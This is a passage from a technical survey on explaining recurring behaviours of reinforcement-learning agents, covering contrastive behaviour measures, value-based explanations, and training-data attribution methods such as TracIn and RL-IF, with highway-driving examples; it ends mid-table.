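A contrastive question also differs from a counterfactual one, which asks what minimal change to the input would change the outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that the distinction blurs when only two outcomes are possible. The highway driver has five actions, so the smallest change that stops it choosing FASTER might make it choose IDLE, which would not explain why it doesn't choose SLOWER.

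### Two ways to subtract

Rachum and colleagues define two contrastive measures. The **action contrast** compares two actions for the same observation:

$$m(\pi)=\pi(a_P\mid o)-\pi(a_Q\mid o)$$

The **observation contrast** compares the same action for two observations:

$$m(\pi)=\pi(a\mid o_P)-\pi(a\mid o_Q)$$

The action contrast and the observation contrast both range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no difference. For example, a driver might choose FASTER with probability 0.6 and SLOWER with probability 0.1 when a car is close ahead, and FASTER with probability 0.8 when the road is clear. When a car is close, the action contrast between FASTER and SLOWER is 0.5, so it makes sense to ask why the driver speeds up rather than slowing down. The observation contrast for FASTER, close car against clear road, is −0.2. The negative score shows, before anyone looks for an explanation, that it would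 be a mistake to ask why the driver is more likely to speed up when a car is close.

As defined, each measure uses only one or two observations, so neither captures a pattern that recurs over many episodes. The remedy is to average over sets of observations, although Rachum and colleagues don't write these versions out:

$$m_{\text{action}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\pi(a_P\mid o)-\pi(a_Q\mid o)\big]$$

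$$m_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}_P}\big[\pi(a\mid o)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mathcal{D}_Q}\big[\pi(a\mid o)\big]$$

For the highway driver, 𝒟_P could be a few hundred observations with a car close ahead, and 𝒟_Q a few hundred with a clear road. Both averages are fixed-observation measures and share the advantages and weaknesses of that family.

The gradient of a difference is the difference of the two gradients, which gives the Difference Condition a rough mathematical counterpart. Suppose a change to the network's parameters raises the probability of FASTER by 0.2 on both close and clear roads. The observation contrast stays the same, so an explanation based on its gradient leaves out that change, just as an explanation of the barn fire leaves out the oxygen.

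### Reciprocity and blind cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates what the subtraction adds. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When they play repeatedly, a player can reciprocate, meaning that it copies the opponent's previous move. The tit-for-tat strategy does this in every round after the first.

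The reciprocity measure from Rachum and colleagues averages the probability that an agent copies the opponent's move, but an agent can match a move without responding to it. If the opponent cooperated in 90% of the sampled rounds, an agent that always cooperates would match it 90% of the time and score 0.9. An observation contrast measures how much more likely the agent is to cooperate after the opponent cooperates than after it defects, so the same agent would score 0.

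| Agent | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Copying measure | Observation contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always defects | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

Someone who asked why the first agent's copying measure is so high would be looking for the origin of a reciprocity that doesn't exist.

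The copying measure can be repaired without a subtraction. If c and d are the probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection, and the opponent cooperated in a share q of the rounds, the measure is

$$q\,c+(1-q)(1-d)$$

With q = 0.5 this equals (1 + c − d)/2, which is the observation contrast on a different scale, so a balanced sample would have ranked the agents the same way. The contrast has two advantages: it doesn't depend on q, and zero has a clear meaning. But it measures only responsiveness, so it can't distinguish an agent that always cooperates from one that always defects.

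The highway collision measure could use a similar baseline. A driver that gives FASTER a probability of 0.7 everywhere scores 0.7 on the FASTER part of that measure, even though it is no more likely to accelerate in dangerous situations than in safe ones. One could subtract from that score its probability of FASTER in similar situations that didn't end in a crash. For the two LEFT observations, a natural foil is the same matrix without the slow car in the next lane. But deleting a car leaves an empty row that, on a busy road, the next-closest car would usually fill, so the driver may never have encountered anything like the edited matrix.

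### What "prefer" can mean

Rachum and colleagues present contrastive measures as a way to turn "why does the agent prefer a to a′?" into "why is m(π) high?". This works if "prefer" means "choose more often". But people might also mean that the agent expects a higher return from a, or that the environment actually rewards a more.

These measures can rank the same actions differently. Suppose a driver's network predicts a return of 5 after FASTER and 4 after SLOWER, but hasn't learned that speeding up here often ends in a crash. If the true average returns are 3 after FASTER and 4 after SLOWER, the driver may choose FASTER more often and value it more highly, even though it brings a lower return on average.

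Methods that explain preferences through value usually compare Q-values, the returns the agent expects after each action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) notes that comparing two Q-values shows how much an agent prefers one action to another, but not the advantages and disadvantages behind the preference. It therefore splits the reward into meaningful types and learns a separate Q-value for each. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from the Atari game Gopher, where the agent moved left without firing. Compared with moving left and firing, this was worth 0.396 more on the gopher component of the reward and 0.047 less on the ground component, so the gopher component accounts for the choice. On the highway, the components would be collisions, speed and lane.

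A driver trained with PPO usually has no Q-values to compare, because its second network predicts the value of a state, not of each action. One could estimate the difference in value between FASTER and SLOWER by running many simulations from the same state, forcing one action or the other at the first timestep, and letting the policy choose every action after that.

Choice and value do match under one kind of training. **Entropy-regularised** reinforcement learning adds a bonus to the reward for keeping the action probabilities spread out. The bonus is their entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, multiplied by a temperature α. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) gives the optimal policy for this objective:

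$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)}{\alpha}\right)$$

V* is the same for every action, so it cancels when one divides the probability of one action by that of another:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi^*(a'\mid s)}=\frac{Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(s,a')}{\alpha}$$

If α is 0.5 and FASTER is worth 1 more than SLOWER, the agent chooses FASTER about 7.4 times as often. For such an agent, "why does it choose a more often?" and "why does it value a more highly?" have the same answer. The values here are Q-values, which include future entropy bonuses as well as rewards.

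The match is less neat if training penalises departures from a non-uniform default policy, a more general setting that *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) describes. The optimal agent's choices then also depend on the default's probabilities. If the default gives FASTER a probability of 0.4 and SLOWER 0.1, the optimal agent chooses FASTER four times as often even when the two actions have the same value.

Other kinds of training don't guarantee this. Without the entropy term, the usual optimal policy always picks the action with the highest Q-value. If FASTER is worth 5.01 and SLOWER 5.00, the action contrast is 1, its highest possible value, even though the expected returns differ by only 0.01. According to *Soft Q Network* (2019), when several actions are equally good, ordinary training may even settle on one of them at random. A PPO driver may also be far from optimal when training stops. Its action contrast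 is therefore evidence of what it tends to do, but not of how much expected return it gains by doing so.

### Differences and ratios

The formula for entropy-regularised agents contains a ratio of probabilities, whereas Rachum and colleagues use a difference. The choice affects which preferences look strong. Here are two imaginary drivers with the same action contrast:

| | Driver C | Driver D |
|---|---|---|
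| Probability of FASTER (fact) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Probability of SLOWER (foil) | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ratio | 2 | 7 |
| Value gap, if both are optimal with α = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

Driver D leans towards FASTER much more strongly when the choice is between these two actions, but it often does something else entirely.

A difference can also change for reasons unrelated to the fact and foil. Suppose driver C becomes more inclined to choose IDLE, and its probabilities of FASTER and SLOWER both halve, to 0.30 and 0.15. The ratio stays at 2, but the difference falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and explaining that fall would mean explaining why the driver idles more.

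Ratios have the opposite fault, since they can be large even when both actions are rare. A driver that chooses FASTER with probability 0.001 and SLOWER with probability 0.0001 has a ratio of 10. The log-ratio is also undefined when the foil has zero probability, and a few observations in which the foil is very unlikely can dominate an average. The difference is better for measuring how much more often the driver speeds up than slows down, and the log-ratio for measuring how strongly it favours one action over the other. Reporting both probabilities is easy and prevents most misunderstandings.

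### What still needs explaining

A contrastive measure makes a question precise but doesn't identify the cause that separates the fact from the foil. Miller made a similar criticism of earlier AI research, most of which addressed contrastive questions without giving contrastive explanations. A user given two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, still has to work out where they differ. Miller also found that people are dissatisfied with statistical generalisations unless a causal explanation comes with them, so an answer such as "the contrast is 0.5" is unlikely to satisfy anyone who asked why.

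The type of contrast determines where to look for the cause. In an observation contrast, the same network produces both probabilities, so its training is shared background and the immediate difference must lie in the observations. But two recorded highway observations may differ in most of their entries, and Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when there are several differences, especially when they have opposite effects.

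One solution is to choose a pair that differs in only one respect. Lipton compares contrastive explanation to John Stuart Mill's *method of difference*, in which an investigator looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one relevant respect. For the highway driver, one could copy an observation, move the car ahead further away and leave everything else unchanged. Any change in the probability of FASTER then comes from the larger gap. This explains what the driver responds to, but not how it came to respond that way.

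The action contrast is harder to fit into Lipton's account, which he says works smoothly only when there are two actual cases, one with the effect and one without. His example of an awkward case is why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. The highway driver's choice between FASTER and SLOWER for a single observation is similar. The driver picks its action by a random draw, and the observation is the same whichever action is drawn. One can still explain why the probabilities are unequal, and a plausible cause is training experience that made FASTER more likely but not SLOWER.

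Even "why is m(π) high?" has an unstated foil, because a number is only high compared with something. An action contrast of 0.5 might be high compared with zero, with another driver's score, or with the same driver's score before the last million timesteps of training. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber distinguish contrasts between properties of one object, between objects, and between times. The two measures from Rachum and colleagues compare probabilities within a single policy. Comparing two drivers, or one driver at two times, also requires subtracting one policy's score from the other's, m(π_A) − m(π_B). This difference is a function of one policy only if the other stays fixed.

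### Comparing the consequences

Researchers were trying to answer contrastive questions about agents well before this. Among methods that explain an action through its expected outcomes, Saulières counts only four papers that compare the agent's action with an alternative. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents an influential early method that compares what would happen under the fact and under the foil.

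Their agent crosses a grid from the bottom left to the top right, avoiding traps and a monster, with a small penalty for entering a forest. A user might ask why it moves up and then right, instead of moving right until it reaches a wall and then up. To answer, van der Waa and colleagues build a *foil policy* from the agent's learned Q-values, Q_t, and a set of bonus values, Q_I, for the actions in the question:

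$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

The bonus shrinks with distance d from the state where the comparison starts, in proportion to e^{−(d/σ)²}. At σ it is 37% of its initial size, and at 3σ it is almost zero. The agent therefore follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to its original policy. Van der Waa and colleagues prefer this to forcing the agent along the suggested route, because it shows how the agent would act if it favoured those moves.

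The bonus must make up for the reward the agent loses by taking the foil action. But the printed formula is the immediate reward of the foil action minus that of the learned action. If the foil action has a reward of −2 and the learned action has a reward of −1, the result is −1, which makes the foil even less attractive. The two terms are probably in the wrong order.

A model of the environment then simulates both policies for a set number of steps. Classifiers translate the simulated states into concepts that users understand, such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap". The explanation lists either the consequences unique to the learned policy or those unique to each policy. Suppose both routes lead through the forest, but the learned route leads to the goal and the foil route leads to the monster. The short explanation is that the agent reaches the goal, and the longer one adds that the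 alternative leads to the monster. Neither includes the forest, because it is common to both routes.

This is a contrastive explanation in Miller's sense, since it identifies a difference. It is less clear whether that difference is a cause of the agent's choice. Miller distinguishes explanation from justification, which shows why a decision is good but not necessarily how the agent reached it. The grid agent never simulated the user's route before moving, so reaching the goal explains its choice only to the extent that rewards for reaching the goal shaped its Q-values. That is likely on a small grid but harder to assume in a complex task. The method also starts from one state at a time, so explaining a habit would require many starting states and a way to combine the results.

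Van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot survey in which 82 people saw pairs of sample explanations for the grid and chose the ones that helped them most. Participants favoured explanations of the agent's whole strategy over explanations of its next action, which fits the case for explaining habits. But the best next move was usually obvious, and van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of it may have seemed trivial. Participants also favoured explanations with ample information, although contrastive explanations were meant partly to limit information. The survey recorded only people's preferences, so it doesn't show whether contrastive explanations help them understand an agent.

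*TalkToAgent* (2025) updates this approach by having a large language model write the foil policy as program code. Users can ask about a different action at one timestep, a change in the agent's general behaviour, or a completely different control strategy. The system simulates the alternative and compares the results. Asking about general behaviour comes close to asking about a habit, but the user describes the habit in words and gets back a simulated scenario, not a measure of the habit's strength.

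### Preference or lack of skill

Comparing two trained agents raises a further problem, which is that they may act differently because they weigh their objectives differently or because one of them is worse at the task. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to separate the two. They run policy A and stop wherever policy B would choose a different action. From that state they run each policy for up to 10 steps, record where each ends up, and then let A continue. They count the disagreement as one of preference if it meets three conditions:

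1. Both policies are confident in their choice. The test converts each policy's Q-values into numbers that sum to 1, using the softmax function, and requires the average of the two highest numbers to exceed 0.8.
2. Both assign a similar value to the state where they disagree, with a gap of less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Both assign a similar value to the state they each end up in, again within 0.1.

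The reasoning is that two competent agents should estimate the same potential in a situation and realise it equally well, even if in different ways. If one agent rates its own outcome much lower than the other rates its own, it is probably less able.

They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into a lane occupied by another car. It could slow down and merge behind or speed up and merge in front. A safety-oriented policy had no reward for progress along the road, and Gajcin and colleagues compared it with four others that had increasing rewards for progress:

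| Weight on progress | Disagreements with the safe policy | Disagreements of preference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,490 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 2,779 | 182 | 7% |
| 3 | 2,464 | 216 | 9% |
| 4 | 2,756 | 927 | 34% |

The policy with a weight of 1 merged behind the other car, as the safe policy did, and the other three merged in front. So the method found differences of preference exactly where the strategies differed. It found none between policies with the same reward and the same amount of training, even though each such pair disagreed in at least 1,843 cases, so counting disagreements alone would have been badly misleading. It also found none between fully trained policies and policies with a tenth of the training.

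The confidence test is weaker than its description suggests. Because it averages the two policies' scores, one policy can pass with a score of 0.61 if the other is certain. The test also depends on the scale of the reward. With five actions, a Q-value 2.8 points above four equal alternatives is enough to score 0.8, but 2.8 points is a tiny margin in a task that awards 1,000 points for merging and deducts 1,000 for a crash. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on thresholds set by hand.

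In Gajcin and colleagues' final explanation, the safe policy "prefers" states with a smaller x, y, heading and speed and a larger steering angle. The explanation lists every feature whose average differs significantly between the two policies' end states, but doesn't indicate which differences matter. It also describes the contrast without identifying its cause, which was known in this experiment because they had set the weight on progress themselves.

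Behaviour measures need the same distinction between preference and skill. Two drivers could both have an action contrast of 0.5 between FASTER and SLOWER when a car is close ahead, one because it hasn't yet learned to foresee the crash and the other because the speed reward outweighs the crashes it does foresee. m(π) doesn't distinguish these cases, even though the first driver may need only more training and the second needs a different reward.

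### Testing a proposed cause

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that scores their responses. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the separating cause when two responses to the same prompt get different scores. A language model trained as an explainer proposes behaviours that are stronger in the higher-scoring response. The method then tests whether adding each behaviour to the lower-scoring response raises its score, and whether removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that response's score.

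For one reward model, 32% of a small explainer's proposals passed both tests before He and colleagues trained it to favour proposals that had passed, and 48% did afterwards. The explainer was given both responses and had to name a difference between them, yet more than half of its proposals still failed at least one test. Finding a difference between fact and foil is evidently much easier than finding one that affects the outcome. The tests are imperfect, since they check only the direction of the change in score, and rewriting a response may alter more than the intended behaviour.

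RewardExplainer explains a reward model's scores, not a policy's recurring behaviour. The equivalent test for the highway driver would alter a proposed cause, such as an observed feature or a batch of training data, and check whether the contrast shrinks.

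## Tracing a behaviour to the training experience that produced it

The cause of an agent's habit may lie in the experience it trained on. If a driving agent speeds up behind other cars on a highway, some of its training records presumably pushed it towards doing so. **Data attribution** tries to find those records by giving each one an **influence score**, which estimates how much that record raised or lowered a chosen quantity. Rachum and colleagues propose using a behaviour measure as the quantity. They have not implemented this, but other researchers have tested the underlying method on an agent's actions and return.

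### From a training step to a score

The underlying method is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to estimate how much each training example affected a model's prediction. The same calculation works for any quantity f(θ) that has a gradient.

Suppose the agent learns by **stochastic gradient descent** (SGD). At each step j, SGD takes a small group of records, called a minibatch, and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that most improves the training objective L on those records. PPO maximises its objective, so the step is

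$$\theta_{j+1}=\theta_j+\eta\sum_{i\in\text{minibatch}}\nabla L(\theta_j,z_i)$$

where z_i is a record and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If the step is small, f changes almost in a straight line along it. A first-order expansion then gives

$$f(\theta_{j+1})-f(\theta_j)\approx\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot(\theta_{j+1}-\theta_j)=\eta\sum_i\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla L(\theta_j,z_i)$$

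The change in f is now a sum with one term for each record. A term is positive if the direction that improves the objective on that record also raises f, and negative if it lowers f. A record's TracIn score is the sum of its terms over all the steps that used it.

Computing these gradients at every step takes a lot of computation, so Garima and colleagues compute them only for a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that this can make the estimates less accurate. An earlier survey, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), calls the assumptions behind TracIn's ideal form unrealistic because they include single-record minibatches and SGD without momentum.

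### Applying TracIn within one PPO round

TracIn also assumes a fixed set of training data, but in reinforcement learning, training on a record changes the policy, which changes the records collected later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by considering one PPO round at a time. Once PPO has collected a round's batch, it only adjusts the parameters, so the data stay fixed for the rest of that round.

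Each record covers one timestep and includes the observation, the action, the reward and PPO's estimate of the advantage. Hu and colleagues score it against two targets. The action target is the log-probability of one action for one observation:

$$f^{\text{action}}(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$$

To find out what taught a driver to brake at a particular moment, one would set a to SLOWER and o to the matrix the driver observed.

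The return target stands in for the expected return, which would be noisy and would need fresh rollouts:

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\hat A_{\text{ref}}(o,a)\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o)\big]$$

Here π_ref is the policy at the start of the round, so the batch already contains the observations, actions and advantage estimates (Â) used in the formula. The target rises when the policy gives more probability to actions that turned out better than expected.

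In their standard tasks, a batch had 2,048 records, and PPO passed over it ten times in minibatches of 64. Each record therefore appeared in 10 of the round's 320 steps, and its score is the sum of ten dot products.

### Bad advantages and a driver that learns to brake

The training records that lowered the return most had inaccurate advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid that the agent must cross without falling into a hole, they included bad moves with a positive estimate and good moves with a negative one. PPO makes an action more likely if its estimated advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so these records pushed the agent towards bad moves and away from good ones.

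To check the pattern, Hu and colleagues averaged over many trajectories to get a better estimate of each advantage, and multiplied it by the one PPO had used. The product is positive when the two agree in sign, and it tended to fall as records became more harmful. (Their text calls the correlation between influence and this product negative, which would mean the opposite. But their plot uses each record's rank, counting from the most helpful, and a negative correlation with that rank fits the finding.)

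Their highway experiment comes closest to explaining a habit. They trained a driver among ten other vehicles, chose a situation in which it was following another car, and looked for the records that most raised the log-probability of SLOWER there. The top records changed over training in three phases:

1. At first, they were records in which the driver chose SLOWER and the advantage was positive, or chose something else and the advantage was negative. The traffic situation hardly mattered.
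2. Later, the same pattern held, but the top records came from similar situations, in which the driver was also following another car.
3. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and noise dominated them.

Hu and colleagues measured the change with a quantity called roughness, which is high when records from similar situations have very different influence scores. They rescaled the scores so that the largest was 1, squared the difference in score between each pair of records, and averaged the results, giving more weight to pairs from similar situations. Roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and stayed low in the third. The same phases appeared in Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height.

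The similarities come from the final network, so high roughness early in training means that influence did not yet follow the distinctions the driver would eventually learn. This is a plausible account of how braking developed, but it only describes the scores. Testing them would mean removing the top records, repeating the training and checking whether the driver still learned to brake.

Hu and colleagues did run tests of this kind for the return. They removed the records with negative return scores from a round's batch, repeated the round from the same starting policy, and mostly got a better policy than before. Removing a similar number of random records mostly made the policy worse. They then filtered every round this way and matched ordinary PPO in 20–67% fewer training rounds, depending on the task.

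That range is somewhat optimistic, because they tried discarding different fractions of the negative records and reported the best result for each task. The scores can also fail when training goes wrong. In one highway round where ordinary PPO made the driver worse, filtering made it worse still. The return target uses the same advantage estimates as PPO, so it is reliable only if those estimates are right on the whole.

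### Substituting a behaviour measure

The adaptation that Rachum and colleagues propose is to replace f with m:

$$I_i=\nabla_\theta m(\pi_\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta L^{\text{PPO}}(\theta,z_i)$$

Both gradients are computed at the start of the round, a shortcut that Hu and colleagues also use for filtering. A positive score means the record strengthened the behaviour. One could then add up the scores by round to see when the behaviour emerged, or look at what the highest-scoring records have in common.

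The braking experiment is almost an example of this. The tailgating measure averages 1 − π(SLOWER|o), so a record that makes SLOWER more likely in those situations lowers the measure.

A toy driver shows the calculation in full. It has only two actions, FASTER and SLOWER, and two possible observations, (1, 0) for a clear road and (1, 1) for a car close ahead. Its policy is logistic:

$$\pi_\theta(\text{FASTER}\mid o)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot o}}$$

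Both weights in θ start at zero, so the driver chooses FASTER half the time in either situation. Let m be the average probability of FASTER over the two observations. The gradient of a logistic probability p is p(1 − p)o, which here is 0.25 times the observation. The average of (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) gives

$$\nabla m=(0.25,\ 0.125)$$

Suppose the batch has two records. In the first, the driver chose FASTER with a car close ahead, and the advantage was 2. In the second, it chose SLOWER on a clear road, and the advantage was 1. At the start of a round, the new and old policies are the same, so clipping has no effect and a record's PPO gradient is its advantage times ∇log π(a|o). ∇log π is (1 − p)o for FASTER and −p·o for SLOWER.

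| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Action | FASTER | SLOWER |
| Advantage | 2 | 1 |
| PPO gradient | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0) |
| Score for m | 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375 | −0.125 |

The first record pushed the driver towards speeding up, and the second pushed it away from speeding up a third as strongly. A record of the driver choosing FASTER on a clear road with an advantage of −1 would also score −0.125, because with only two actions, discouraging FASTER is the same as encouraging SLOWER.

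The two scores add up to 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted rise in m is 0.025, and the actual rise is 0.02496. With a learning rate of 1, the predicted rise is 0.25 but the actual rise is 0.22, because the straight-line approximation is less accurate over a longer step. Researchers can make the same comparison for a real agent by calculating m before and after each round. If the summed scores do not predict even the direction of the change, there is little reason to trust the individual scores.

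### Averages and contrasts

Influence scores are linear in the target. If m is a weighted sum of other quantities, a record's score for m is the same weighted sum of its scores for those quantities. This links behaviour measures to the single-action target that Hu and colleagues have already used. Since ∇π = π∇log π, a record's score for an average probability over n observations is

$$I_i(m)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(a\mid o_k)\,I_i^{\text{action}}(o_k)$$

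This is the average of the single-action scores, each weighted by the action's current probability. In the toy example, the first record's single-action scores for FASTER are 1 with a car close ahead and 0.5 on a clear road. Weighting both by 0.5 and averaging gives 0.375, as before. Explaining the actions one at a time and combining the scores with these weights therefore gives exactly the same answer as explaining the measure directly. Explaining the measure takes less computation, because it needs only one target gradient for the whole set of observations.

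The weights also affect which records stand out. If the driver currently chooses FASTER with probability 0.01, a record with a single-action score of 1 contributes only 0.01 for that observation, even though it raises the action's probability by a large proportion. The average log-probability may therefore be more useful for learning how a rare habit first appeared.

For a contrastive measure, the score is a difference of two scores. Here are the toy records again, with the contrast between FASTER with a car close ahead and FASTER on a clear road:

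| Score for | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| π(FASTER), car close ahead | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| π(FASTER), clear road | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Average of the two | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Contrast (close minus clear) | 0.25 | 0 |

The second record lowers both probabilities equally, so it helps explain how often the driver speeds up in general but not why the driver treats the two situations differently.

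The closest thing to a real test on a behaviour comes from language models. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, and filtered out records with negative return scores. This removed about half the data and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter. The reward came mainly from a toxicity detector, so the return was nearly a measure of the behaviour. This is encouraging, but the behaviours that most need explaining are those the designers did not intend, and the reward cannot be used to measure them.

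### What a score leaves out

A score covers only the record's direct effect on the current round. Suppose a record teaches a driver to move into crowded lanes. It may have no effect on how the driver brakes, and so score zero for tailgating in that round. But in later rounds the driver will meet more close cars, and those encounters may teach it to tailgate. Adding up scores over all of training would still miss this indirect effect, and Hu and colleagues warn that such errors could compound exponentially from round to round.

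A score also doesn't measure what would have happened without the record. If fifty similar records all raise the probability of FASTER until clipping stops them, all fifty get positive scores, but removing one may make almost no difference because the other forty-nine would raise the probability nearly as far. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation".

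The derivation also assumes SGD, while PPO implementations usually use Adam. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients (momentum) and divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradients, so its first step moves every parameter by about the same distance. This can reverse the sign of the predicted effect. If the toy driver's total training gradient is (0.3, −1), the summed score is 0.3 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.125 = −0.05, so m should fall under SGD. But Adam's first step would raise the first weight and lower the second by about the same amount, so m would rise.

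Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters outside reinforcement learning. They left single examples out of one training step, reran the rest of training, and compared the results with estimates from SGD-influence, a more elaborate method related to TracIn. They then derived a version of SGD-influence for AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence in some of their experiments, where 1 means the estimates rank the examples perfectly.

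| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | Estimate assuming SGD | Estimate for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00005 | 0.432 | 0.825 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Accounting for the optimiser improved the estimates in every case, but they remained poor at high learning rates. Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation. This error grows with the size of each step and with the number of steps between the example and the end of training, which makes it harder to trace a behaviour back through a long training run.

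Hu and colleagues largely avoided the mismatch by training with SGD in five of their six standard tasks, including the highway task. Their results on those five tasks do not show how well the scores would work for a typical driving agent trained with Adam.

### An attempt that failed on the highway

Rachum had already built Experience Breakdown, a method for explaining behaviour metrics. For any such metric, it finds the training timesteps that, according to Rachum, most encouraged the agent to learn the measured behaviour. Rachum calls the strength of this encouragement *steerage*.

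Rachum first demonstrated this kind of tracing on an eight-cell corridor adapted from a textbook exercise. The agent has to reach the right-hand end but cannot tell which cell it is in, and in one cell the controls are reversed. It soon settled on moving right about 83% of the time. Experience in the reversed cell kept pushing it towards "left", even after the policy had stopped changing. A stable behaviour can therefore be a balance between experiences that push in opposite directions.

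The corridor also shows that a single record can be misleading. The timestep with the strongest push towards "left" came from the cell next to the goal, not from the reversed cell as one would expect. Rachum explains that an agent that moves left from the cell next to the goal is still only two steps away, so its return is better than the corridor's average and the training algorithm treats "left" as a good choice. Moving right from that cell has an even larger advantage, so the cell's total push is towards "right". Adding up scores by situation is therefore safer than looking only at the top records. The misleading timestep resembles the harmful records in FrozenLake, where a poor move also had a positive advantage.

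Experience Breakdown then failed on the driving task, where Rachum reported in March 2026 that its output had no explanatory power in almost all attempts. Rachum gave two likely reasons. One was that clipping and momentum made the parameter updates point in a different direction from the training gradient. This bias lasted for hundreds of rounds in some runs, and steerage was sometimes negative while the behaviour was increasing. The other was that records with high steerage often seemed to have little to do with the behaviour.

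In April, Rachum wrote again that the method had not worked, although it had worked in earlier multi-agent experiments, perhaps because the observations there were smaller and simpler. Fixing the method was one of two directions being considered for future research.

These failures also matter for the adaptation that Rachum and colleagues propose, although it starts from a different method. The first failure would affect any method that predicts the update from the plain training gradient, and the toy driver trained with Adam shows how it can happen.

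The second may not be an error. In the toy example, slowing down on a clear road also makes the driver less likely to speed up behind another car, because both situations share a weight. The score of −0.125 is correct, but it would puzzle someone looking for records about tailgating. In the first phase of the braking experiment, the top records likewise matched on the action but not on the traffic. A contrastive measure removes the shared effect in the toy example, but it may not be enough on the highway, because a real network shares its weights in more complicated ways.

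### Following a record into later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, try to overcome the single-round limit and give scores a counterfactual meaning. (Hu and Wu are among them.) They begin by defining the quantity they want to estimate, which is how much the target would change if training had skipped a record in one minibatch and then carried on:

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z)=f(\theta_T^{-z})-f(\theta_T)$$

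LOO stands for "leave one out", θ_T denotes the final parameters, and θ_T^{−z} denotes what they would have been without that use of record z. "Carried on" includes collecting new data with the changed policy. If f were a behaviour measure, a negative value would mean the record had increased the behaviour, which is the opposite of the TracIn convention.

Retraining once for every record would be far too expensive, so Liu and colleagues estimate the difference in parameters, Δ, and follow it through training. It starts as

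$$\Delta=\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta,z)$$

where b is the minibatch size and ℓ is the PPO loss, which is the objective with its sign reversed. At each later step it becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=(I-\eta H)\,\Delta_{\text{old}}+B\,\Delta_{\text{start}}$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the minibatch, and Δ_start is the difference at the start of the current round. The score is the dot product of the final Δ with ∇f(θ_T).

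The first term is the *optimisation effect*. A small change in the parameters slightly changes every later gradient, which can shrink or amplify the original change. The second term is the *sampling effect*, which arises because a changed policy collects different data. It is zero for the rest of the round in which the record was used, because PPO has already collected the batch for that round.

The effects compound over rounds. In a simple case with one parameter and one step per round, if the optimisation effect multiplies Δ by 0.9 each round, 35% of Δ remains after ten rounds. If the sampling effect raises the multiplier to 0.95, 60% remains. Liu and colleagues prove that the gap between the full estimate and one without the sampling effect can stay small over many rounds, but their proof assumes that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the record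 was used.

A record that seems harmful in the short term can be beneficial in the long run, as Liu and colleagues found in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Single-round scores also tended to be too high for records from late in an episode.

To test the scores, they could not simply remove one record at a time, because its effect usually disappears in the randomness of training. Instead they removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records each, retrained 32 times for each subset, and checked whether the summed scores predicted the average change. The training covered two consecutive rounds, and new rollouts came from the changed policy. These are the rank correlations:

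| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
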